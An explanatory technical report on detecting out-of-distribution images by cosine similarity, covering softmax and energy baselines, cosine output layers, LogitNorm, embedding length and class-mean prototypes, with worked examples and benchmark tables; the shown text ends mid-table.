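# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by cosine similarity to class means and class-name prompts

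## Background: scores, thresholds and embeddings

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes and ordinarily cannot output "none of these". Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags pictures that belong to no class on the list. One family of methods does this by measuring angles between vectors. A neural network turns a picture into a vector, its embedding, and each class has one reference vector, its prototype. If the embedding points well away from every prototype, the picture is flagged as OOD. The prototype can be a weight vector from the classifier itself, the average embedding of the class's training images (a class mean), or the embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" (a text prototype). Text prototypes require a model that embeds text and images in the same space.

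### What counts as out-of-distribution

A phone app that identifies 120 dog breeds has no output for "not a dog". Its 120 output probabilities add up to one, so if someone photographs a wolf, the app names a breed, perhaps Siberian Husky, unless a separate check rejects the picture first. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (Techapanurak and Okatani, 2021) describes a similar app that, given a photo of a sofa, could well answer "Bull Terrier" with high confidence. A high probability is weak evidence that the answer makes sense. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits gave its top class an average probability of 91% when fed random noise. The wolf is a harder case than the sofa or the noise because it looks like several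 of the classes. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses dog and wolf as its example of "near" OOD, as opposed to "far" OOD.

A picture is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the classes in the task's label set, and OOD otherwise. A cartoon of a beagle is therefore still ID for the dog app. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) call a change like the cartoon a covariate shift, because the correct label stays the same. They call the arrival of a new class a semantic shift, which is the kind of shift this report covers.

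Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, explicitly define ID as the classes of the task at hand and OOD as everything outside them, regardless of what the network saw in pretraining. A wolf would still be OOD for the dog app even if the pretraining data contained thousands of wolves. In an earlier test, Techapanurak and Okatani trained a classifier on 20 dog breeds and held out five others, including the Shiba Inu and the Yorkshire Terrier, as OOD. Some of their networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which covers 118 dog breeds, and they kept this overlap on purpose because practitioners would run into it too.

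Older definitions of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs referred to test samples from a different distribution than the training data. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition no longer works for models like CLIP (described below), whose pretraining covers a vast range of concepts. They define OOD by the user's list of class names instead. The term is still not fully settled. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may recognise a concept perfectly well even if it is outside the label set. They call a concept OOD for a given model when the similarity between its picture and its name falls below a threshold calibrated for that model. Across 37 vision-language models, the share of picture-and-concept pairs above the threshold ranged from 1.3% to 79.8%.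 This definition measures the model's vocabulary, but the dog app needs the label-set definition because it has to reject the wolf however well the network matches it to the word "wolf".

### From a score to a detector

A detector has two parts. The score $S(x)$ assigns a number to each picture $x$, by convention higher for pictures that look ID. The threshold $\lambda$ turns the number into a decision:

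$$G(x) = \text{ID if } S(x) \ge \lambda, \text{ otherwise OOD.}$$

Designers usually choose $\lambda$ so that about 95% of ID pictures pass. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that this choice needs no OOD data, which helps because nobody can collect examples of everything a camera might meet. However, the designer controls only one of the two error rates. About 5% of ID pictures are rejected, but the share of OOD pictures that pass isn't set in advance.

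That share is FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, and lower is better. "Positive" means ID, so a false positive is an OOD picture that the detector accepts.

The other standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of ID pictures accepted against the share of OOD pictures accepted as $\lambda$ varies over all values. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret the area as the probability that a randomly chosen ID picture scores above a randomly chosen OOD picture. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel prefer AUROC to accuracy because a detector can be accurate without distinguishing ID from OOD pictures. For example, if 99 pictures in 100 are ID, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate.

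Some made-up scores show how the two measures behave. Suppose that sixteen of 20 dog pictures score above 0.80 and the other four score 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30. Five OOD pictures score 0.75, 0.55, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10.

- **FPR95.** Accepting 95% of the dogs means accepting 19 of 20, so the threshold sits at 0.50. Two of the five OOD pictures (0.75 and 0.55) clear it. FPR95 is 40%.
- **AUROC.** There are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs of one dog and one OOD picture. The sixteen high-scoring dogs win all 80 of their pairs. The dogs at 0.70 and 0.60 win four each, the one at 0.50 wins three and the one at 0.30 wins two. That makes 93 wins, so AUROC is 93%.

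If the dog at 0.50 scored 0.35 instead, the threshold would have to drop to 0.35 to keep 19 dogs, a third OOD picture would pass, and FPR95 would jump to 60%. AUROC would fall by only one point. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring few per cent of ID pictures, while AUROC averages over all of them, so a method can be excellent on one measure and mediocre on the other.

### Scores from a classifier's last layer

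The obvious place to look for a score is the classifier's own output. A deep classifier splits into a feature extractor, which computes the embedding $z$ of the picture, and a last layer, which holds one weight vector $w_k$ and one number $b_k$ (the bias) for each of the $K$ classes. The last layer computes a logit for each class,

$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k,$$

and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

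$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\ell_j}}.$$

Three scores come straight from these quantities, and they are the baselines against which later methods compete:

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_k p_k, \qquad S_{\text{MaxLogit}} = \max_k \ell_k, \qquad S_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\ell_k}.$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP). *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit, and *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score. Energy itself is the negative of the last formula, so ID pictures have low energy. Liu and colleagues flip the sign to keep the convention that ID pictures score higher. Their general version also divides the logits by a temperature, which is set to 1 here.

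The three differ in what they discard. Take three classes and two pictures, one with logits (9, 4, 3) and one with logits (5, 0, −1). The second set is the first with 4 subtracted throughout. Softmax cancels any such constant, so both pictures get an MSP of 0.991. MaxLogit gives 9 and 5, and the energy score 9.01 and 5.01. Liu and colleagues show a real pair like this from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An ID picture and a picture of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. The algebra behind it is short. Taking logarithms of the MSP formula gives

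$$\log S_{\text{MSP}} = S_{\text{MaxLogit}} - S_{\text{energy}}.$$

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID pictures, and the subtraction throws much of that signal away.

MSP has a second weakness when classes resemble each other. If a picture is plainly of a dog but could show either of two similar breeds, logits of (9, 9, 3) give an MSP of only 0.50, while MaxLogit is still 9. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute MSP's poor performance on ImageNet-1k, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, to this splitting of probability among similar classes. With ImageNet-1k as ID and pictures of textures as OOD, FPR95 was 68% for MSP and 56% for MaxLogit. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are quite distinct, the two scores had nearly equal AUROCs of 90.22% and 90.08%. Huang and Li (2021) varied the number of ImageNet classes in *MOS*, and the FPR95 of MSP rose from 17.34% at 50 classes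 to 76.94% at 1,000. This is consistent with the explanation, though adding classes also gives an OOD picture more classes to resemble.

How much the replacements improve on MSP depends on the setting. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, switching from MSP to energy lowered average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. When Huang and Li compared the two scores on ImageNet-1k, the drop was only from 77% to 71%. In 2025, Li and colleagues still described MSP as highly competitive.

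All three scores depend on the embedding $z$ only through the logits. Any part of $z$ perpendicular to every weight vector adds nothing to any logit, so two images that differ only in that part receive identical scores. *CORE* (2026) calls this limitation a blind spot. It is one reason to compare the embedding itself with a prototype.

### Cosine similarity and CLIP

The comparison here is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

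$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1. The cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25 = 0.96, and that of (3, 4) and (−4, 3) is 0.

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is the main example of a model trained on cosine similarity from the start. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it at OpenAI on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet and described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each ends in a linear projection into a shared space, where every vector is rescaled to length one.

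CLIP trains on batches of $N$ image-text pairs. For each batch, it computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, which gives an $N \times N$ table whose diagonal holds the true pairs. Each row is a classification problem, to find which of the $N$ texts belongs to a given image, and each column is the same problem with images and texts swapped. The loss is the cross-entropy, which penalises giving the right answer a low probability, averaged over rows and columns. Minimising it raises the $N$ similarities on the diagonal relative to the $N^2 - N$ others. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each step compares 32,768 right pairings with about a billion wrong ones.

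Classification uses the same comparison. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a beagle.", and the text encoder embeds the prompts. The predicted class is the one whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. This is called "zero-shot" classification because it needs no labelled pictures of the classes. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

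Radford and colleagues observe that this procedure is an ordinary last layer in which the embeddings and weight vectors have length one, there is no bias, and the text encoder generates the weights. A text prototype therefore takes the place of $w_k$ above, and CLIP has the same problem as the dog app. Every image had its true text in the batch during training, but in use CLIP picks the nearest prompt even when all of them are far from the image. Ming and colleagues give the example of a tree classified as a bird. A zero-shot detector has to flag the tree using only the class names and the pretrained model.

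### The usual test

Most published results for these methods come from one benchmark, which uses ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution (ID) data and four image sets that Huang and Li assembled in 2021 as the out-of-distribution (OOD) data. For three of the sets, they chose classes by hand to avoid overlap with ImageNet. They used the fourth, a texture dataset, in full.

| OOD set | Content | Size |
|---|---|---|
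| iNaturalist | 110 plant classes | 10,000 images |
| SUN | 50 nature-related scene classes, such as forest and iceberg | 10,000 images |
| Places | 50 scene classes | 10,000 images |
| Textures | surface patterns, the full dataset | 5,640 images |

Ming and colleagues used the same four sets for CLIP, and *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still reports results on them, along with two newer sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. The hand selection was imperfect. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) reported in *In or Out?* that 59.5% of the Places images they sampled contained ImageNet objects.

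Researchers disagree somewhat about how hard the benchmark is. Miyai and colleagues consider its OOD sets far from ImageNet in meaning and possibly easy to separate. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, list iNaturalist as near-OOD and, of the benchmark's four sets, only Textures as far-OOD. For a test closer to the wolf problem, Ming and colleagues made two small sets of ImageNet classes, ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, with similar classes in each, such as dog in one and wolf in the other.

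Results on any of these sets also depend on the particular network used. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 ResNet-50 models that differ only in how they were trained, averaging AUROC over 21 detection methods and eight OOD sets. A model's classification accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict how well it detected OOD images.

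## Using the angle instead of the logit

The logit of the previous section already contains a cosine. With $\|v\|$ for the length, or norm, of a vector $v$, the logit of class $k$ is

$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k = \|w_k\|\,\|z\|\cos(w_k, z) + b_k.$$

Each class has a weight length $\|w_k\|$ and a bias $b_k$ that are the same for every picture. Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat the weight length as a constant, because training leaves the weight vectors almost equally long, and drop the bias for simplicity. Apart from that constant, the logit is then the cosine multiplied by the embedding length $\|z\|$. This length is the same for every class, so without biases it cannot change which class has the highest logit, but it does change the value of that logit, which a detector compares with a threshold.

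To see the danger, suppose the dog app has two classes, beagle and husky, with weight vectors of length 1 and no biases.

| Picture | Length of $z$ | Cosine with beagle | Cosine with husky | Logits | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | (8, 3) | 0.993 |
| Sofa | 20 | 0.5 | 0.2 | (10, 4) | 0.998 |

The sofa's embedding lies 60° from the beagle vector, while the real beagle's lies only 37° from it. But the sofa's embedding is twice as long, so the sofa gets the higher maximum logit, MSP and energy score (10.00 against 8.01 for energy). The beagle has the higher maximum cosine, so that score ranks the two pictures correctly. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) argues similarly that the cosine alone can replace the maximum logit that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed.

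### A cosine output layer

One can compute the cosine from an ordinary classifier after training, or build it into the classifier. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, did the second. They kept the network as it was up to the embedding and replaced the last layer:

1. The new layer computes the cosine similarity of $w_k$ and $z$, written $\cos\theta_k$, for each class, with no bias.
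2. A small side branch computes one positive number, the scale, from the same embedding: $s = \exp(\mathrm{BN}(w_s \cdot z + b_s))$. BN is batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales a quantity so that it has a standard mean and spread over a batch of pictures.
3. The class probabilities are the softmax of the scaled cosines, $p_k = e^{s\cos\theta_k} / \sum_j e^{s\cos\theta_j}$.
4. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy on labelled ID pictures.
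5. In use, the detector compares the largest cosine with a threshold. If the picture passes, the network outputs the class with that cosine, and $p_k$ as its probability.

The scale $s$ is needed because cosines only run from −1 to 1. With ten classes and no scale, a cosine of 1 for the right class and −1 for the other nine gives the right class a probability of only 45%. With 100 classes, the maximum is 7%. Cross-entropy would then keep penalising pictures that the network already classifies perfectly. Multiplying the cosines by $s$ raises this maximum. $s$ is the inverse of a temperature, as later sections use the term, except that the network computes a separate value for each picture.

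The detection score is the largest cosine, without the scale $s$ or the softmax. The scale depends on $w_s \cdot z$, which varies with the length of $z$, so including it would make the score depend on length again. Applying the softmax would also give the score MSP's weakness with similar classes.

Techapanurak and colleagues also switched off weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero during training, for the last layer. The length of $w_k$ cancels out of the cosine, so the penalty has no effect on how large this layer's outputs can get. They found that detection improved without it.

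Face-recognition networks had used scaled cosines before, usually with an extra layer in front of the cosine layer. The embedding in a typical image network is an average of non-negative values, so all embeddings lie in one narrow part of the space, and the extra layer lets them spread out. OOD detection worked better without this layer. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and shrunken ImageNet pictures as OOD, the best AUROC was 97.66% without it and 94.71% with it.

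### What it gained and what it cost

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID data, with two network designs and five training runs of each. The OOD images came from other datasets and were resized or cropped to the same 32 × 32 pixels. Techapanurak and colleagues noticed that the commonly used cropped images had a black frame two pixels wide, which a detector might respond to instead of the content, so they also tested versions without the frame.

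The table gives AUROC in per cent for one of the networks, a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-100. ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector were leading methods at the time.

| OOD set | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Largest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, resized | 76.67 | 86.28 | 97.82 | 95.84 |
| LSUN scenes, cropped, no frame | 79.17 | 88.06 | 91.13 | 94.92 |
| SVHN house numbers | 79.82 | 93.46 | 97.96 | 97.52 |
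| Food-101 | 89.25 | 90.76 | 91.15 | 92.53 |

The cosine layer beat MSP by 16 to 19 points on the first three sets, but by only 3 on the food photographs of Food-101. It was about even with the Mahalanobis detector on this network. On the other network, a DenseNet, it beat the Mahalanobis detector on nearly every set. On Food-101, the largest cosine gave 90.79%, compared with 67.14% for the Mahalanobis detector.

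The angle accounts for less of the improvement than the headline result suggests. In an ablation on WRN-28-10 with the resized TinyImageNet pictures, Techapanurak and colleagues added only the learned scale to an ordinary network, keeping its usual logits. This raised AUROC from 89.22% to 95.74% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.59% to 88.70% on CIFAR-100, while the full method reached 97.66% and 95.84%. The scale alone therefore gave well over half of the improvement in both cases. The paper leaves open why the method works so well. Two of the same researchers later returned to an ordinary output layer. In *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability*, Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021) trained on deliberately corrupted pictures and thresholded how spread out the softmax probabilities were.

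Using cosine similarity lowered classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 81.04% to 78.53% for WRN-28-10 and from 76.97% to 75.65% for the DenseNet. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points. Techapanurak and colleagues suggest using the cosine network only for detection and a standard network for classification, which requires training and running two networks.

### Tuning without OOD pictures

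The comparison above favors the older Mahalanobis detector, because it was tuned on samples from the OOD set used to test it. ODIN nudges each input picture slightly in the direction that raises its score, since this was observed to help ID pictures more than OOD pictures. It requires a choice of nudge size and softmax temperature. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from a picture's features to the class means, allowing for how much the features vary in each direction. It also needs a nudge size, as well as weights for combining several layers of the network. The original papers chose all of these settings using samples from the OOD set under test, which a real user wouldn't have.

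The cosine detector has no such setting to tune. It learns its scale during training on ID images, and its threshold is also set from ID images. Learning the scale matters because a fixed scale would be another setting to tune. When Techapanurak and colleagues set $s$ by hand, the best of four values was 32 on CIFAR-10 and 64 on CIFAR-100, and using 64 on CIFAR-10 cut AUROC from 96.53% to 87.06%.

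They also ran a fairer comparison, in which each method could be tuned on one OOD set but was tested on all the others. The cosine detector performed best throughout, while the Mahalanobis detector's results varied widely with the tuning set. The Mahalanobis detector was best at detecting clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST after tuning on handwritten digits or letters, and best at detecting shrunken ImageNet pictures after tuning on scenes or random noise. Skipping the input nudge also saves time. On WRN-28-10, the cosine detector took 0.22 seconds to process a batch of 128 pictures, compared with 0.61 for ODIN and 1.61 for Mahalanobis.

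Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, reached almost the same layer from a probability argument. A classifier's output is the probability of a class given that the picture is ID, which is a ratio:

$$p(y \mid \text{ID}, x) = \frac{p(y, \text{ID} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)}.$$

For a sofa, the probability of "ID and a beagle" might be 0.09 and the probability of "ID" 0.10. Both are correctly low, but their ratio is 0.9, so the app labels the sofa a beagle with 90% confidence. Hsu and colleagues therefore built the logit as a fraction, $\ell_k = h_k(x)/g(x)$, hoping that the numerator and denominator would learn to behave like the two probabilities. They tried three choices for $h_k$, and the cosine of $w_k$ and $z$ proved the most robust. The divisor $g$ is a learned number between 0 and 1, so $1/g$ scales the cosine as $s$ does. Detection again uses the largest cosine.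 They kept ODIN's nudge but chose, from six sizes, the one that raised the scores of ID pictures most, so this method needs no OOD pictures either.

Results were similarly strong on the CIFAR tests. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC against house numbers rose from 78.1% for MSP to 95.9%. Accuracy also fell by a similar amount, from 78.5% to 75.8% for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, but heavy dropout (randomly blanking part of the embedding during training) reduced the decline to one point.

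Another experiment by Hsu and colleagues gives more reason for caution. They trained a classifier on photographs of 173 of the 345 classes in DomainNet, which includes photographs, sketches and other kinds of picture for each class. This let them vary the class and the style separately.

| Test pictures | Class | Style | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, largest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the other 172 classes | new | same | 75.1 | 69.8 |
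| Sketches of the training classes | same | new | 75.5 | 84.5 |
| Sketches of the other classes | new | new | 81.8 | 89.1 |

The cosine score was better at detecting a new style but worse at detecting a new class. Under the label-set definition, a sketch of a known class is ID, so part of the improvement comes from rejecting images that the detector should accept. The CIFAR tests can't separate the two effects, because house numbers differ from CIFAR photographs in both class and appearance. This is one experiment on one network, but it is the closest of these tests to the example of the wolf in the dog app, and there the cosine score did worse than plain MSP.

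### Length as a source of overconfidence

Both cosine layers discard the length of the embedding. Whether they should is disputed, and the case for doing so starts from how cross-entropy affects length. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) consider the vector of all $K$ logits, $\ell = (\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K)$. Multiplying this vector by a number above 1 keeps the predicted class the same but raises its probability. For example, logits of (2, 1) give the first class a probability of 73%, and logits of (8, 4) give it 98%. So once the network classifies a training picture correctly, it can keep lowering the loss just by lengthening this vector. When Wei and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, the average length grew for both ID pictures and pictures of house numbers, ending at 12.80 and 10.91 respectively, and confidence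 rose for both.

Their remedy, LogitNorm, divides the logit vector by its own length inside the training loss:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\ell_y/(\tau\|\ell\|)}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/(\tau\|\ell\|)}},$$

where $y$ is the true class and $\tau$ a small constant (0.04 for CIFAR-10), needed for the same reason as the scale $s$. Lengthening the logits no longer lowers the loss, and only a change of direction can. With CIFAR-10 as ID and MSP as the score, average FPR95 over six OOD sets fell from 49.52% to 15.65%. Generalized ODIN scored 25.24% on the same sets. On CIFAR-100 FPR95 fell from 79.82% to 58.49%.

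LogitNorm still uses length at test time, however, because the detector takes the softmax of the raw logits. After this training, the average length was 1.48 for ID pictures and 0.49 for house numbers. The ratio had risen from 1.2 to 3, so length separated the two kinds of picture far better than before. The improvement came from removing the reward for length from the loss, not just from making the logits shorter. When Wei and colleagues added a penalty on length to the ordinary loss, the averages were 1.90 and 1.74, and FPR95 was 57.62%, worse than with no penalty.

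LogitNorm has problems of its own, which Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, trace to the embeddings. They show that the length of the logit vector is roughly proportional to the length of the embedding, so that dividing by one is much like dividing by the other. In their experiments LogitNorm squeezed the embeddings into a few directions and towards the origin. Their version, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by a different quantity, the average distance from $z$ to the boundaries between the predicted class $m$ and each of the others:

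$$D(z) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne m} \frac{|(w_m - w_j)\cdot z + b_m - b_j|}{\|w_m - w_j\|}.$$

This also removes the constant $\tau$. Ding and colleagues tested all three losses on ImageNet-1k with MSP as the score. The near-OOD images came from SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD images came from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

| Training loss | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 |
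|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.02 | 65.68 | 85.23 | 51.45 |
| LogitNorm | 74.62 | 68.56 | 91.54 | 31.32 |
| ELogitNorm | 76.88 | 64.54 | 93.19 | 27.74 |

Nearly all of the benefit is on far-OOD pictures. On near-OOD pictures, LogitNorm did worse than plain cross-entropy, and ELogitNorm did better by less than a point. Cross-entropy beat both on SSB-hard taken by itself, and on near-OOD pictures for CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet. Wei and colleagues found that LogitNorm left accuracy about the same, but Ding and colleagues measured a drop from 77.25% to 76.34% on CIFAR-100. ELogitNorm's accuracy there was within 0.1 points of cross-entropy's when it was trained for 200 passes over the data instead of 100.

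### Length as evidence

Other researchers keep the length in the score on purpose. An early example is Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, who trained without class labels. Their network learned to give two altered copies of one picture a high cosine similarity and different pictures a low one, with rotated copies counting as different pictures. Their basic score multiplies angle by length:

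$$S(x) = \max_m \cos(z(x_m), z(x)) \cdot \|z(x)\|,$$

where $x_m$ runs over individual training pictures instead of class prototypes. Both factors, they report, were surprisingly effective. Their explanation is that training lengthens the embeddings of ID pictures because this is an easy way to lower the loss. That can't be the whole story, since a loss made of cosines doesn't change when an embedding gets longer, and the lengthening would have to be a side effect of how training moves the weights. Their best results (an average AUROC of 94.3% when a single CIFAR-10 class is ID, against 90.1% for the best earlier method) come from the complete system, so they don't measure what length adds.

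Zhang and Xiang measured this by splitting the maximum logit into two factors, the largest cosine (MaxCosine) and the length of the embedding (MaxNorm), and using each alone as a score. They tested both scores with an ordinary last layer and with a cosine layer, each trained with three losses. Focal loss gives more weight to images the network finds hard, and centre loss adds a penalty for distance from the class mean. The figures are AUROCs averaged over six OOD sets, with CIFAR-100 as ID.

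| Last layer | Loss | MaxCosine | MaxNorm | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cross-entropy | 81.78 | 56.93 | 80.96 |
| Ordinary | Focal | 81.52 | 43.85 | 80.18 |
| Ordinary | Centre | 78.96 | 64.88 | 78.98 |
| Cosine | Cross-entropy | 84.14 | 76.39 | 82.53 |
| Cosine | Focal | 90.90 | 69.85 | 83.41 |
| Cosine | Centre | 77.40 | 89.85 | 89.62 |

This largely settles the dispute. In an ordinary classifier, embedding length detects out-of-distribution inputs about as well as chance, and sometimes worse, so multiplying the cosine by it usually hurts. The harm is small, though, at 0.8 points with cross-entropy. After training on angles, length is informative, and with centre loss it beats the cosine by 12 points. Zhang and Xiang explain this much as Wei and colleagues do. Training with an ordinary layer can lower the loss by lengthening the embeddings of easy pictures without improving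 on hard ones, so length comes to reflect how easy a picture was. Training with a cosine layer can't lower the loss this way.

Several other methods remove embedding length from training and use it afterwards. Noh, Jeong and Lee (2023), in *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, train on cosines and then combine embedding length with a Mahalanobis distance. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) rescale embeddings to length one during training. They argue that this frees length from neural collapse, the tendency of cross-entropy training to shrink each class to a single point, so length retains more information. Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2024), in *T2FNorm*, also normalise embeddings during training.

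The most recent case, *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026), comes from self-driving cars. It adds a small trained module to a detector that finds objects in laser scans. The module maps each object's features to a vector $v$ in CLIP's text space, and *ALOOD* compares $v$ with text prototypes such as "This object is a pedestrian". With the largest cosine alone, the scores of known and unknown objects overlapped heavily. Multiplying it by $\|v\|$ separated them better, and the same multiplication helped when MSP or energy replaced the largest cosine. On nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, the final score had an FPR95 of 37.26%, compared with 44.60% for MSP on the original detector. The training loss uses only cosines, so the length of $v$ was free to vary, as in the lower half of the table above. Kösel and colleagues suggest that the length is informative because the module was trained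 only on known objects and responds differently to others.

Even after training on angles, whether the cosine or the length works better depends on the OOD images. For ImageNet-1k, Zhang and Xiang trained two cosine networks, one with focal loss to supply the cosine and one with centre loss to supply the length. Length had the higher AUROC on the plant images of iNaturalist (97.88% versus 93.77%), while the cosine had the higher AUROC on Textures (94.35% versus 85.21%). Adding the two scores, after rescaling them to the same typical size, gave the best average AUROC over the four usual OOD sets, 93.16%, versus 92.35% for length alone and 91.10% for the cosine alone. However, the sum requires two trained networks, and it was slightly worse than length alone on iNaturalist, SUN and Places.

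## Class means as prototypes

Unlike the cosine layers of the previous section, class means don't require training a new network. Anyone with an ordinary trained classifier and its training data can compute one mean per class and use it in place of the classifier's weight vector for that class.

### The algorithm

1. Run each training picture through the network once and keep its embedding $z$.
2. For each class $k$, average the embeddings of its $N_k$ pictures: $\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i = k} z_i$.
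3. Divide each $\mu_k$ by its own length and store it.
4. For a new picture $x$ with embedding $z$, compute $S(x) = \max_k \cos(\mu_k, z)$.
5. Flag the picture as OOD if $S(x) < \lambda$, with $\lambda$ set on ID pictures as before.

*A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduced this detector in 2023 as Class Typical Matching (CTM). The original last layer still labels the images that the detector accepts, so classification accuracy doesn't change.

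Using class means takes little memory or computation. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 numbers, so the means of 1,000 classes take up about 8 megabytes. Scoring a picture takes about 2 million multiplications, compared with roughly 4 billion for the network itself. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, timed CTM on single pictures from four datasets and found it between 0.6% faster and 4.3% slower than MSP. Setting up the detector takes one pass over the training set, and often a small part of the set is enough. On ImageNet-1k, Wang and Xiao found that class means from six pictures per class performed nearly as well as means from twelve.

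CTM averages the raw embeddings and then normalises the mean, which gives long embeddings more influence on its direction. For example, the training embeddings (6, 0) and (0, 2) have a raw mean of (3, 1), which lies 18° from the first and 72° from the second. Normalising them to length one before averaging puts the mean at 45° from each. In practice the choice seems to matter little. Wang and Xiao also tested a version that normalises embeddings before averaging and uses only 80 pictures per class (12 for the ImageNet sets). Its AUROC stayed within 1.8 points of CTM's on every benchmark, although CTM used all the training pictures.

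### The 2023 results

The CTM tests used a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with six OOD sets, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k with the usual four. All detectors in a comparison used the same unmodified network. The figures are percentages averaged over the OOD sets. KNN is a nearest-neighbour detector, defined below.

| Score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | ImageNet-1k FPR95 |
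|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.73 | 92.46 | 80.13 | 74.36 | 66.95 |
| Energy | 26.55 | 94.57 | 68.45 | 81.19 | 58.41 |
| Mahalanobis | 31.42 | 89.15 | 55.37 | 82.73 | 87.43 |
| KNN | 16.61 | 96.71 | 42.34 | 87.56 | 54.32 |
| CTM | 18.23 | 96.40 | 41.76 | 89.11 | 38.9 |

CTM beat MSP and energy by a wide margin on all three. On the CIFAR sets it roughly tied with KNN, which had an advantage because its reported score was the best of six settings for the number of neighbours.

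CTM has a weakness on pictures of places that is not visible in its averages. With CIFAR-100 as ID, CTM accepted 88% of the Places365 pictures at the 95% threshold, compared with 79% for energy. The pattern was stronger in a second ImageNet test, which used the smaller network MobileNetV2. CTM had the lowest average FPR95 there (52.82%, against 54.20% for ODIN), but this was because of its low FPR95 on Textures (14.49%). On SUN and Places it did about 9 points worse than energy, and its average AUROC of 84.39% was slightly below energy's 84.91%.

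### Means versus weights

Unlike the maximum logit, CTM ignores vector lengths and uses class means in place of weight vectors. An ablation in *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests these two changes separately. Each cell gives AUROC, with classification accuracy in brackets.

| Network and ID set | Unmodified network | Cosine with weights | Cosine with class means |
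|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-10 | 91.29 (94.84) | 92.49 (94.82) | 92.49 (95.02) |
| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 77.39 (75.95) | 79.77 (75.93) | 86.95 (75.03) |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.62 (94.52) | 94.40 (94.55) | 96.40 (94.40) |
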